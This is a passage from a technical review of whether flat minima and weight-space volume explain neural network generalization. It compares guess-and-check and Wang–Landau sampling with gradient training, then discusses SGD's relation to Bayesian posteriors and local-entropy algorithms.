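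These are worst cases, as Schliserman and colleagues acknowledge. The construction needs 2^n weights for n examples, or about 10^18 weights for 60 examples, and they leave open whether there are problems in which every flat minimizer fails. Vardhan and colleagues add that the construction depends on inputs made of zeros and ones. With Gaussian inputs, no coordinate is exactly zero in every example.

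### Conditions under which flatness is enough

The positive result of Vardhan and colleagues, described earlier, rests on the size of the output weights. Allowing for rescaling, and taking the incoming weights of each of the m hidden units to have norm 1, they find that the flattest solutions are those with no large output weight, meaning that each is at most of order 1/m. The proof that such solutions generalize expands the average squared error on new data into (average y²) − 2 · (average of y times the output) + (average squared output):

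1. Call the average squared label P.
2. If every output weight is at most √(P/φ)/m, where φ is the average squared output of one hidden unit, the network's average squared output is at most P.
3. On the training data the output equals y, so the average of y times the output is about P. No hidden unit has a large output weight, so the average on new data is close to this.
4. The error is therefore at most about P − 2P + P = 0.

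Step 2 needs this particular limit on the output weights. If they could be twice as large, the last term could reach 4P and the argument would only bound the error by 3P. The proof therefore covers fewer solutions than the paper's stated result, which includes all solutions whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest. Vardhan and colleagues also note that the theorem holds with high probability for one given solution, not for all the flattest solutions at once. It therefore doesn't strictly cover a training method that chooses among them after seeing the data.

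The conditions on the data are also demanding. In the experiments described earlier, the label noise at the strictest setting could have a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, for labels of size around 1. When the labels depended on half of the 100 input directions, which a network of this kind cannot represent well, the flattest solution had a high test loss.

The relative flatness theory of Petzka and colleagues requires that the training examples represent the full distribution in the network's feature space, and that labels stay constant in small neighbourhoods there. Han and colleagues illustrate the need for the first condition with a network that can be flat and still fail, because it groups its training examples perfectly by class but sends test examples to the wrong groups. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. According to Vardhan and colleagues, when the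 number of examples is about equal to the input dimension d, the bound shrinks only as d^(−1/d), which is still 0.95 for d = 100.

### The Bayesian and coding reply

Defenders of the Bayesian and coding arguments can answer that neither implies the flattest solution is best. Only one part of the negative log evidence is smaller for flatter solutions, and the misfit grows faster than that part as examples are added. With enough examples, the theory therefore favors a sharper solution that predicts better, even though it takes more bits to specify, as in the earlier trade-off between loss and λ.

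The coding argument leads to the same conclusion. Sending the labels of 60 MNIST images directly takes 199 bits, so a network whose weights need 10,000 bits cannot shorten the message, however well it generalizes. For 60,000 images the labels take 199,000 bits, and the same network can easily save more bits than its weights need. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built this trade-off between bits for the weights and bits for the labels into flat minimum search.

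The reply explains the comparison across data sizes, but it does not resolve every conflict. When two regions fit the same data equally well and their weights are equally close to the prior's centre, the evidence is higher for the flatter one. Experiments with fixed data have tested that prediction, with mixed results.

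## Do networks drawn at random by volume generalize?

The minima compared so far all came from gradient training, so those experiments cannot separate the effect of volume from the effect of training. If networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill more of weight space, then a solution sampled in proportion to volume, without training, should generalize about as well as a trained network.

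### Guess and check on a few dozen examples

Guess and check draws weights at random from a prior until the network fits the training data. The result is a random sample from the prior restricted to weights that fit, so any bias toward some fitting networks over others must come from the architecture and the prior.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. A function that labels inputs by coin flips fits n two-class examples with probability 2^−n, so 16 examples take about 65,000 draws and 32 examples take 4.3 billion. With ten classes, 32 examples would take 10^32. Direct tests therefore use two classes and a few dozen examples at most.

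Chiang et al. (2023), whom Scherlis and Belrose credit with the volume hypothesis, ran such tests in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and found that guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. According to the slides for their conference talk, they redrew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted all the training data and its loss was below a threshold. They also tested a pattern search that uses no gradients, and its accuracy was comparable to SGD's too. But pattern search moves step by step through weight space and does not sample by volume, so this result shows only that good generalization doesn't require gradients.

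Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

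Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is nearly zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly. The gradients then vanish, and SGD stops while the decision boundary is still close to those examples. Smaller weights did not improve guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged.

The second problem was with how Chiang et al. compared networks at equal loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its data pushes the loss towards zero without changing any predicted label, so they divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This product overstates how strongly the output can respond to the input, and the overstatement tends to grow with width. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix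 has a norm of 10 but leaves the length of every input unchanged.

Peleg and Hein divided instead by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, measured on the training and test images. At a fixed normalized loss, guess and check became more accurate with width under the first correction but less accurate under this one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main comparisons on average test accuracy, which needs no correction.

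By that measure, SGD beat guess and check on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, and the further training improved nearly all of them. They conclude that functions that generalize well occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

Guess and check accepts any network that fits the training examples, whereas SGD keeps moving the decision boundary away from the examples after fitting them. This might explain some of SGD's higher accuracy, but probably not all of it. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its normalized losses were comparable to those of guess and check, but it was still more accurate at equal loss.

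### What determines the error of a random fit

The test error of guess and check depends on how much of weight space has each error rate. Let ρ(r) be the share of weight space whose networks have error rate r on new data. A network with error rate r labels n random examples correctly with probability (1 − r)^n. Averaged over training sets, the volume of fitting networks at error rate r is therefore proportional to

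ρ(r) · (1 − r)^n.

The first factor, ρ(r), usually grows steeply with r because far more weight settings classify badly than well, while the second, (1 − r)^n, shrinks steeply. A randomly drawn network that fits the training data has an error rate close to the r at which the product peaks. If ρ(r) grows as r^a, the peak is at r = a/(a + n). With a = 100, such a network has an error rate of about 50% after 100 training examples and about 9% after 1,000.

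Belcher, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *Generalisation and the Risk-Entropy Curve*, relate the exponent a to the number of directions around the best weights in which the error changes, so the exponent resembles the learning coefficient. They argue that the exponent matters little in practice, because at realistic n the peak lies where ρ(r) no longer follows the power law. The curve there depends heavily on the data.

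They tested this on MNIST with a small convolutional network. They sampled weights with probability proportional to (1 − r)^n using the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a random change to the weights, always accepts it if the target probability rises, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. They estimated r on a validation set. The sampled networks had higher error than networks trained on n images.

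Belcher and colleagues attribute such gaps to averaging over training sets. The fraction of high-error networks that fit a given training set is usually smaller than the average, so the formula overstates the error of a random fit. But the trained networks may also have done better because gradient training finds better solutions, and the comparison cannot separate these two causes.

### Wang–Landau sampling

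A method from statistical physics, Wang–Landau sampling, estimates volumes for larger training sets without waiting for a lucky draw. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with A correct training examples and Q correct test examples, or the corresponding volume if the weights are continuous. Physicists call this the density of states, and its logarithm the entropy. The procedure divides the possible values of (A, Q) into cells and estimates g for each, as follows:

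1. Set the estimate of ln g to zero in every cell, and set a correction c to 1.
2. Propose a small random change to the current weights, and compute the new training and test accuracy, (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Add c to the estimate of ln g for the cell where the walk now is, and count the visit.
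5. When the least visited cell has at least 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts and halve c. Stop when c is tiny.

Without the acceptance rule in step 3, the walk would spend time in each cell in proportion to its size. If one cell seems 1,000 times larger than its neighbour, the rule accepts every proposed move into the smaller cell but only one in 1,000 moves back. The walk visits all cells equally often only when the size estimates are right, up to a common factor. It can therefore compare regions whose sizes differ by many orders of magnitude. Among the cells where every training example is correct, the one with the largest g gives the test accuracy that guess and check would return.

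### The high-entropy advantage

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) was the first of these studies to look at generalization. Zhang used 40 training points from two interleaved spirals, and networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, giving 116 to 258 weights in total. He limited each weight to a range set by the width of the layers. At each level of training loss, he compared the average test accuracy, weighted by volume, with the average for 100 networks trained by Adam.

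The volume-weighted average accuracy was higher than the trained networks' accuracy in all eight comparisons (83–87% against 71–78%). This is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. However, the trained networks were a weak baseline. Extending training from 2,000 to 5,000 passes through the data raised their accuracy by two to four points, and Zhang used only one learning rate.

Zhang and others then extended the method to larger problems with Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, which makes the walk more efficient by using the gradient of the loss to move the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied it to spirals, house prices, images and a language task. They report that high-entropy networks, those that fill the most volume at a given training loss, generally outperform networks trained by methods such as SGD.

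According to the version published in April 2026, the advantage is more pronounced in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappears once the network is wide enough. Networks used in practice are usually wide, so this exception concerns the case that is most important for the volume hypothesis to explain.

### Binary networks with 30 to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the two sets of results differ because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues, as Pakman and colleagues describe it, had used many. To study sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues ran Wang–Landau sampling on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with balanced training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes.

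Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so g is a count of networks. The base network has one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights. A deeper one has a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one has 151,862 weights. Each proposal flipped about three to nine weights and required re-evaluating the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. To make this feasible, they split the accuracy range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. The longest run took 645 hours.

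They compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with the test accuracy of binary networks trained by gradient descent with Adam. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling gives 28.5% with 30 examples, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600, while gradient descent reaches 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The table gives the accuracy gap for all six combinations of data and network, and the ratio of the two error rates, calculated from the accuracies.

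| Data and network | Gap in accuracy (points) at 30 / 300 / 600 examples | Random error ÷ gradient-descent error at 30 / 300 / 600 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 1.6 / 1.4 / 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 1.7 / 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 1.2 |
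| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 1.7 / 1.7 / 1.6 |

The gap shrinks as data are added, except for the deeper network on MNIST between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training dominates when data are scarce and that the effect of volume appears as more are added. They argue that this resolves the earlier contradiction.

### Does a shrinking gap settle the dispute?

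The gap in accuracy between two learners shrinks as both approach perfect accuracy, even if one always needs more data to reach the same accuracy as the other. Suppose their errors start at 40% and 20%, and both halve each time the data double. The gap falls from 20 points to 10 and then to 5, but the worse learner always needs twice as much data. The ratio of errors is therefore a fairer test. On MNIST this ratio is higher at 600 examples than at 30 for all three networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it falls.

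In all six cases, random sampling with 600 examples is less accurate than gradient descent with 300. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling reaches 75.0% accuracy and gradient descent reaches 83.2%.

On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient-trained networks may have been poorly trained. When the data doubled from 300 to 600 images, the accuracy of gradient descent stayed at about 76.5% for the base network and fell from 72.8% to 71.0% for the deeper one. The optimizer was probably limiting accuracy, which would shrink the gap between the gradient-trained and randomly drawn networks. Peleg and Hein raised a similar objection to the original experiment. The gap also depends on which training method is used as the baseline. Small-batch training was less accurate than full gradient descent in 16 of the 18 cases. Measured against small-batch training, the gap for the base network on MNIST at 600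 examples is 6.7 points instead of 13.5.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the density of fitting networks, as a function of accuracy, becomes more sharply peaked as data are added. They read this as typical solutions converging on a narrow range of accuracies, but it also makes networks at a given distance from the peak rarer. Their walks covered a range of only 10 points around the peak, so the study did not measure how rare gradient-trained accuracies are when they lie further away. The density falls off so quickly, though, that such networks must be extremely rare, so gradient descent does not behave like a random draw in these experiments.

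Data size also doesn't fully explain Yang and colleagues' results. Their training sets ranged from 40 to 2,500 examples, which overlaps with the range in which Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling did worse than gradient descent. The 40 points on the spirals may constrain a two-dimensional problem more than 600 images constrain a ten-class one, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale. Random sampling did not catch up with gradient descent in any of the 18 cases, so the crossover that would connect the two sets of results is still an extrapolation.

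The studies also differ in how they select the networks whose test accuracy they compare. Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, require networks to classify every training example correctly, while Zhang and Yang and colleagues fix the training loss. In a high-dimensional region, nearly all the volume lies near the edge, as in a quadratic basin, so most networks selected only for zero training error probably classify some training examples by a narrow margin. When the weights are bounded, a low loss rules those networks out. Networks sampled at low loss might therefore generalize better than networks sampled at zero error, even with the same training data. The existing experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of data size.

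### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved what guess and check does in a simpler problem, recovering an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all of it. The learner represents its guess as a product of d weight matrices of width k, with or without an activation function between them. The test error covers only combinations of entries that the measurements leave undetermined.

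For activations that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), including the linear case, they prove that guess and check becomes useless as the width grows:

1. With independent random weights, the entries of a very wide product behave like independent Gaussian variables of equal variance.
2. The measured combinations of entries are perpendicular to the unmeasured ones, and for such variables perpendicular combinations are independent.
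3. Fitting the measurements therefore says nothing about the unmeasured combinations, and the test error is no better than that of weights drawn without looking at the data.

With Gaussian weights, the remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent from very small starting weights does recover the matrix in a related case, with two linear layers and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

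Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices is almost always close to a matrix of rank one. If the layers are linear, the measurements are suitable and the true matrix also has rank one, the chance that a random draw that fits the data generalizes badly falls as 1/d, where d is the depth. The prior is good here because it matches the target. The theorem doesn't cover true matrices of higher rank, which a very deep random product would rarely resemble.

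In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check generalized better as depth grew but worse as width grew, until it did no better than a random draw. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about width fixes the training loss threshold while the width grows, which leaves open whether a stricter threshold at each width would restore generalization.

The result about width also depends on the test inputs being perpendicular to the training data. In a wide network that classifies photographs, the outputs for two similar images remain correlated, so fitting one constrains the output for the other. This is why the Gaussian process estimates in an earlier section could give useful error bounds for very wide networks. The theorem proves that volume alone can fail to produce generalization, but it doesn't imply that image classifiers become worse with width.

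Experiments on networks disagree about both quantities. The table shows how the accuracy of random fitting networks changes.

| Study | Task | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Spirals | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |
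| Alexander and colleagues | Recovering a matrix | Worse, down to chance | Better |

Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks were no more likely to fit the data by chance, although SGD's accuracy improved with width. So in their setting, the benefit of width came from training. Deeper networks were less likely to fit by chance, and SGD's accuracy stayed the same or fell with depth. They attribute this to the architecture but expect depth to help when there is enough data.

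Randomly drawn networks that fit the training data therefore do not generally improve with size. This is a problem for the volume hypothesis as an explanation of why larger networks generalize better, but not for the claim that a given architecture has a useful bias.

### Grokking and random labels

Sampling by volume has worked best on modular arithmetic. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by some of the researchers who reported the high-entropy advantage, compares grokking, in which generalization comes after a long delay, to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass instead of a crystal. In this comparison, gradient methods lower the loss too quickly and get trapped in minima that do not generalize. The paper reports a larger high-entropy advantage for grokking than in earlier tasks, and an optimizer based on Wang–Landau molecular dynamics that trains networks that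 generalize without the delay.

In July 2026, the group tested whether high-entropy networks also keep what they have learned (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, *The Grokked Illusion*). They compared two small transformers with about 215,000 weights that had reached 100% test accuracy on addition modulo 67. One came from Wang–Landau sampling and the other from AdamW, a standard optimizer. They then trained both on the original examples plus 500 new ones with arbitrary labels, until the networks had memorized everything.

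The AdamW network's accuracy on held-out sums fell to about 75%, while the high-entropy network kept about 95%. The difference was smaller when the new examples followed an arithmetic rule. With addition modulo 37, the AdamW network kept about 97% and the high-entropy network about 100%. The high-entropy network lost less accuracy even though its weights changed direction more in most layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger region around that network.

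Another possible reason is that the high-entropy network spread its computation over many more directions in weight space. On a measure of how many directions a matrix uses substantially, one of its attention matrices scored 96.8, against 2.2 for the AdamW network. The experiment also used only one starting network of each kind, and its ten repetitions varied only the later training. The two networks also had different training losses before the new examples arrived, about 0.37 for the high-entropy network and about 0.14 for the AdamW network.

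The sampling also fixed the norm of all the weights at 30, which earlier work on grokking had identified as favourable to generalization. AdamW had the same restriction, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the sampled network is typical by volume among networks at a norm chosen because networks generalize there, and guess and check does not use that information.

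## Does gradient training choose regions by volume?

In most of the experiments above, gradient-trained networks generalized better than networks drawn at random by volume, so training is not equivalent to a random draw. It might still follow volume closely enough to explain why networks generalize. How closely it must do so depends on which version of the volume hypothesis one holds:

1. The posterior version: training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at a given w depends only on its prior density and its loss.
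2. The between-basins version: the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior probability, but the weights inside the region need not follow the posterior.
3. The basin-of-attraction version: the set of starting points that training carries to a solution has a size that roughly tracks the solution's volume.

Scherlis and Belrose think the posterior version is probably false for real networks and the between-basins version is more realistic. Gradient descent without batch noise can satisfy the between-basins version only if the basins of attraction match the volumes.

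### Why the posterior version fails on a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss is L(w) = ½ Σ h_i·w_i² and the starting weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. With small steps, gradient descent multiplies each w_i by exp(−h_i·t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, so the standard deviation of w_i also becomes exp(−h_i·t). Under a posterior with a weak prior, the standard deviation would be proportional to 1/√h_i.

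With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the posterior is ten times wider along the flat direction than along the steep one. Gradient descent produces a distribution that is 141 times wider along the flat direction at t = 5 and about 20,000 times wider at t = 10. A displacement of 0.1 along the steep direction and one of 1 along the flat direction both give a loss of 0.005, so the posterior density is nearly the same at both points. At t = 5, gradient descent gives the point along the flat direction a density about e^110 times higher. Stopping at t = 2.3 would match the posterior's width ratio for these two curvatures, but with many different curvatures, no single stopping time would match all the ratios.

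Noise can correct this if it is equally strong in every direction. With noise of strength T, the weights settle into a distribution with variance T/h_i along the i-th direction, which has the same shape as the posterior. Smith and Le point out that SGD would behave this way if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and at all places. In practice, the noise is stronger in steep directions. Suppose its strength is proportional to the curvature, adding variance at a rate of 2c·h_i for some constant c. Contraction removes variance at a rate of 2h_i times the current variance, so the two balance when the variance is c. The weights then spread equally in every direction, and the steep direction in the example contributes 100 times as much excess loss as the flat one, whereas under the posterior they would contribute equally.

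*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that this bouncing approximates the posterior if the settings are tuned for that purpose. The result applies only to the neighbourhood of one optimum.

Reaching the right distribution also takes a long time. In *Entropy-SGD*, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) computed the Hessian of a convolutional network with about 47,000 weights trained on MNIST. About 94% of its eigenvalues were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, while the largest was almost 40. Plain gradient descent diverges along a direction of curvature 40 if the learning rate exceeds 0.05. At that learning rate, 10,000 steps shrink a displacement along a direction of curvature 0.0001 by only 5%. Langevin dynamics would sample the posterior in principle,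 but Scherlis and Belrose note that it would need unrealistically long runs.

These failures concern how the weights spread within one basin. Along directions that the data don't determine, the posterior has the same spread as the prior, and gradient descent barely changes the spread set at initialization. The argument therefore doesn't refute the claim that training chooses between basins by volume.

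### What a tiny probability rules out

If random weights have a one in 10^(3.6×10^8) chance of landing in Pythia 31M's region, as estimated earlier, no training run could find that region by random search. But the between-basins version compares only regions that already have low loss. If another region with the same loss had a chance of one in 10^(3.7×10^8), the first region would be 10^(10^7) times as large, and a method that sampled low-loss regions in proportion to their volume would almost always end in the first rather than the second.

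To make this precise, let V_A be the prior probability of a low-loss region A, P_A the probability that training ends there, and ρ_A = P_A/V_A the factor by which training has concentrated probability in A. For two such regions,

ln(P_A/P_B) = ln(V_A/V_B) + ln(ρ_A/ρ_B).

Before training, ρ is 1 everywhere. Training may raise it by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude, but any increase that A and B share cancels when the two are compared. Scherlis and Belrose propose a restricted form of the hypothesis, in which the volume term remains larger than the density term at the end of training.

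This is a weak condition. Suppose V_A is 10^−1,000, V_B is 10^−1,010, and training ends in A nine times as often as in B. Volume alone predicts odds of ten billion to one, so the density term must cancel about nine of the ten orders of magnitude. The volume term is still larger, so the restricted hypothesis counts as true even though volume predicts the odds very poorly. When the two terms have opposite signs, the condition guarantees only that training ends in the larger region more often than in the smaller one.

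For a direct test, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the probability that a random initialization leads to a given behaviour after training. One could then compare this probability with the volume of the region where training ends.

### How often training finds each function

Counting functions instead of regions makes a comparison possible on small problems. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how often training produces each function and how often Bayesian sampling does. Their main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units:

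1. Take 10,000 MNIST images, labelled as even or odd, for training, and 100 others for testing. Functions that fit the training set can differ only in their 100 test labels, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, of them.
2. Train a million networks from independent random starts, stopping each one as soon as it classifies every training image correctly, and count how often each function appears.
3. Draw a million functions from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process, and count again.

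The two sets of frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and the functions compared were all vastly more probable than the average of 10^−30. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

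Mingard and colleagues found similar but often looser agreement for convolutional networks on clothing images, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD, including Adam. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images made the agreement tighter. They conclude that the bias towards functions that generalize is present before training and that SGD adds second-order corrections.

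The agreement is impressive, but having 10^30 possible functions makes the test look harder than it is. The networks average fewer than two errors per 100 images, so nearly all of them agree on most images. Ten ambiguous images are enough to produce 1,024 functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one probability per image. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the same images are difficult for both training and Bayesian sampling.

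Unlike guess and check, the posterior in this experiment uses squared loss, so it favours networks whose training outputs are close to +1 or −1, which classify their training examples by a wide margin. This may partly explain why Bayesian sampling matched SGD here, while guess and check fell well short of gradient descent in the previous section. For cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues computed posterior probabilities only for functions that training had already found, so those comparisons could not reveal probable functions that training misses.

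The match broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. Trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so training found many functions with low posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues argue that on clean labels, the volumes of functions differ by so many orders of magnitude that functions with larger volumes almost inevitably have larger basins of attraction. Random labels reduce these differences, so other influences on training matter more.

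Training settings also mattered on clean labels. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512, and raising the learning rate fourfold at 512 lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so volume cannot explain why the error more than doubled. Volume may explain why these networks are right on about 98% of images rather than 50%, but not why one training method does better than another.

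### SGD as diffusion

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) treats the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. How far a particle spreads in such a material depends on how the pores connect as well as on their volume. The low-loss weights are the pores, and the learning coefficient λ describes their geometry. The distance the weights travel grows as t^(s/2λ), where s measures how fast the volume visited by SGD grows. Ordinary diffusion would give t^(1/2).

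Under this theory, the weights settle locally into a density proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where D depends on λ and on the length scale at which one observes the motion. With a flat prior, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nL(w)), so SGD's distribution is a tempered posterior, meaning the posterior raised to a power, here 1/(nD).

Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than Langevin sampling of the posterior did. After they corrected for the tempering, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. But they chose the length scale by how well the predicted distribution fitted the observed one, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. They also derived the formula for a region where λ is constant, so the formula alone does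 not determine how probability divides between regions with different λ.

Their measurements also cast doubt on the assumption that SGD reaches a steady state across regions. For ResNet18, λ was 72 and s was 0.57, which gives an exponent of 0.004, so running SGD ten times longer would increase the distance travelled by about 1%. Movement this small cannot redistribute the weights between distant regions, so any match between regions must come from the starting points or from early training.

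In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved copies at many points, and continued training each copy with gradient descent on the full data set. Without batch noise, a copy descends within the valley it already occupies, so its endpoint identifies that valley. Copies saved later in training ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. Copies saved after a certain time all ended at solutions that made nearly the same test errors, which means that SGD had stopped moving between valleys. This "freezing" usually happened by the time the network fitted all its training labels.

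A repeat of the experiment used learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same starting weights for each setting. Runs with noisier settings froze later and ended in flatter valleys. Since the starting weights were the same, the differences came from the noise and the settings. With SGD, a starting point therefore has a probability of reaching each valley instead of belonging to one basin of attraction.

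A simple model shows why noise favours flat valleys by more than their volume alone would. Suppose two valleys are equally deep, but one has four times the curvature of the other. The sharp valley is then half as wide, so volume alone favours the flat one by two to one. (The paper's formula for this baseline gives four to one, which overstates the effect of width.) If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the flat valley has a quarter of the sharp valley's effective temperature. Ignoring factors that vary slowly, the rate of escape from a valley is proportional to exp(−barrier/temperature). If the barrier is 3 times the temperature in the sharp valley, it is 12 times the temperature in the flat one, so escapes from the flat valley are about e^9, or 8,100, times rarer.

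Doubling the noise in this example cuts the ratio to e^4.5, or about 90, which seems to contradict the finding that noisier training ends in flatter valleys. But in Yang and colleagues' model, stronger noise also keeps the network moving between valleys until later in training, when the barriers are higher and the valleys flatter, and this delay outweighs the weaker preference for flat valleys.

Under this mechanism, SGD reaches flat regions because of its dynamics, whereas under the volume hypothesis it reaches them because they are large. The evidence comes from small image tasks, and Yang and colleagues measured flatness using only the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, which reveal little about volume. Test accuracy also varied only slightly between settings, so the experiments explain why SGD ends up in flat valleys better than they explain generalization.

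### Rare flat regions in networks with binary weights

In one model from statistical physics, efficient algorithms do not choose regions by volume. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, analyse a network with N weights, each +1 or −1, that classifies αN random patterns by the sign of a weighted sum (α here is the number of patterns per weight, not the prior precision). A solution is a setting of the weights that classifies every pattern correctly. The volume of a set is the number of settings in it, so it does not depend on scale or choice of coordinates.

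The margin κ of a solution is the smallest amount by which a weighted sum, divided by √N, clears the decision threshold. The number of solutions with margin at least κ grows as exp(N·φ), where φ falls as κ rises. If φ is 0.01 lower at some positive margin than at zero margin, then in a network of 10,000 weights, solutions with at least that margin are e^100 times rarer than solutions in general. Nearly all solutions therefore have a margin close to zero.

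These typical solutions are isolated, meaning that the nearest other solution differs in a fixed fraction of all the weights. Solutions that share a larger margin are also far apart from one another, but each is surrounded by exponentially many solutions with smaller margins, because small changes to the weights leave some of the margin intact. At α = 0.5, solutions with a margin above about 0.04 lie in dense regions that extend over long distances. A uniform draw from all solutions would almost certainly return an isolated one, yet simple algorithms find the rare dense regions.

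This contradicts the between-basins version. A dense region is far larger than any isolated solution, but the isolated solutions together make up almost all of the volume. An algorithm that chose regions in proportion to volume would almost never end in a dense one. The basin of attraction of the dense regions must therefore be far larger than their share of the solutions.

The dense regions change as patterns are added. Solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.833, but above α ≈ 0.729 even those with the largest margin no longer lie in regions that extend smoothly to long distances. Baldassi and colleagues propose using such changes to estimate where algorithms can find solutions efficiently.

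Because the labels in this analysis are random, it cannot show which solutions generalize. Earlier work on learnable problems found that the numerous narrow minima generalize poorly and the rare wide ones almost optimally. This analysis is also limited to very large N and simple architectures, and it uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous. With continuous weights, a solution with a positive margin always has some volume around it, so it cannot be isolated. But *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuous network with one hidden layer in which rare flat minima also coexist with narrower ones.

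### Local entropy and the algorithms built on it

The local entropy mentioned earlier also measures how dense the solutions are around a point in the binary network. There it is the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance from the point, divided by N. For continuous weights, Chaudhari and colleagues define it as

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−L(v) − γ|v − w|²/2) dv,

where v runs over all weight settings and γ sets how strongly the integral concentrates near w. At a quadratic minimum w*, this equals −L(w*) − ½ Σ ln(1 + h_i/γ) plus a constant. That is Laplace's formula for the log evidence with n = 1 and a prior of precision γ centred on the minimum itself, so maximizing local entropy rewards both low loss and flatness.

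Suppose a network with one weight has a sharp minimum with curvature 100 and loss 0, and a wide one with curvature 1 and loss 0.5. With γ = 1, their negative local entropies are 2.31 and 0.85, apart from the constant, so minimizing negative local entropy favors the wide minimum despite its higher loss. With γ = 1,000, the values are 0.05 and 0.50, so it favors the sharp minimum.

The gradient of −F is γ(w − ⟨v⟩), where ⟨v⟩ is the average of v under the weighting inside the integral. The average lies towards the wider side of the landscape, so following this gradient moves w there. Two algorithms approximate it:

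- Entropy-SGD takes 5 to 20 Langevin steps from the current weights, keeps a running average of the positions it visits, and then moves the weights towards that average.
- Replicated-SGD trains several copies of the network with ordinary SGD and regularly pulls each copy towards their common mean. The copies can all have low loss while staying apart only if the region between them is wide.

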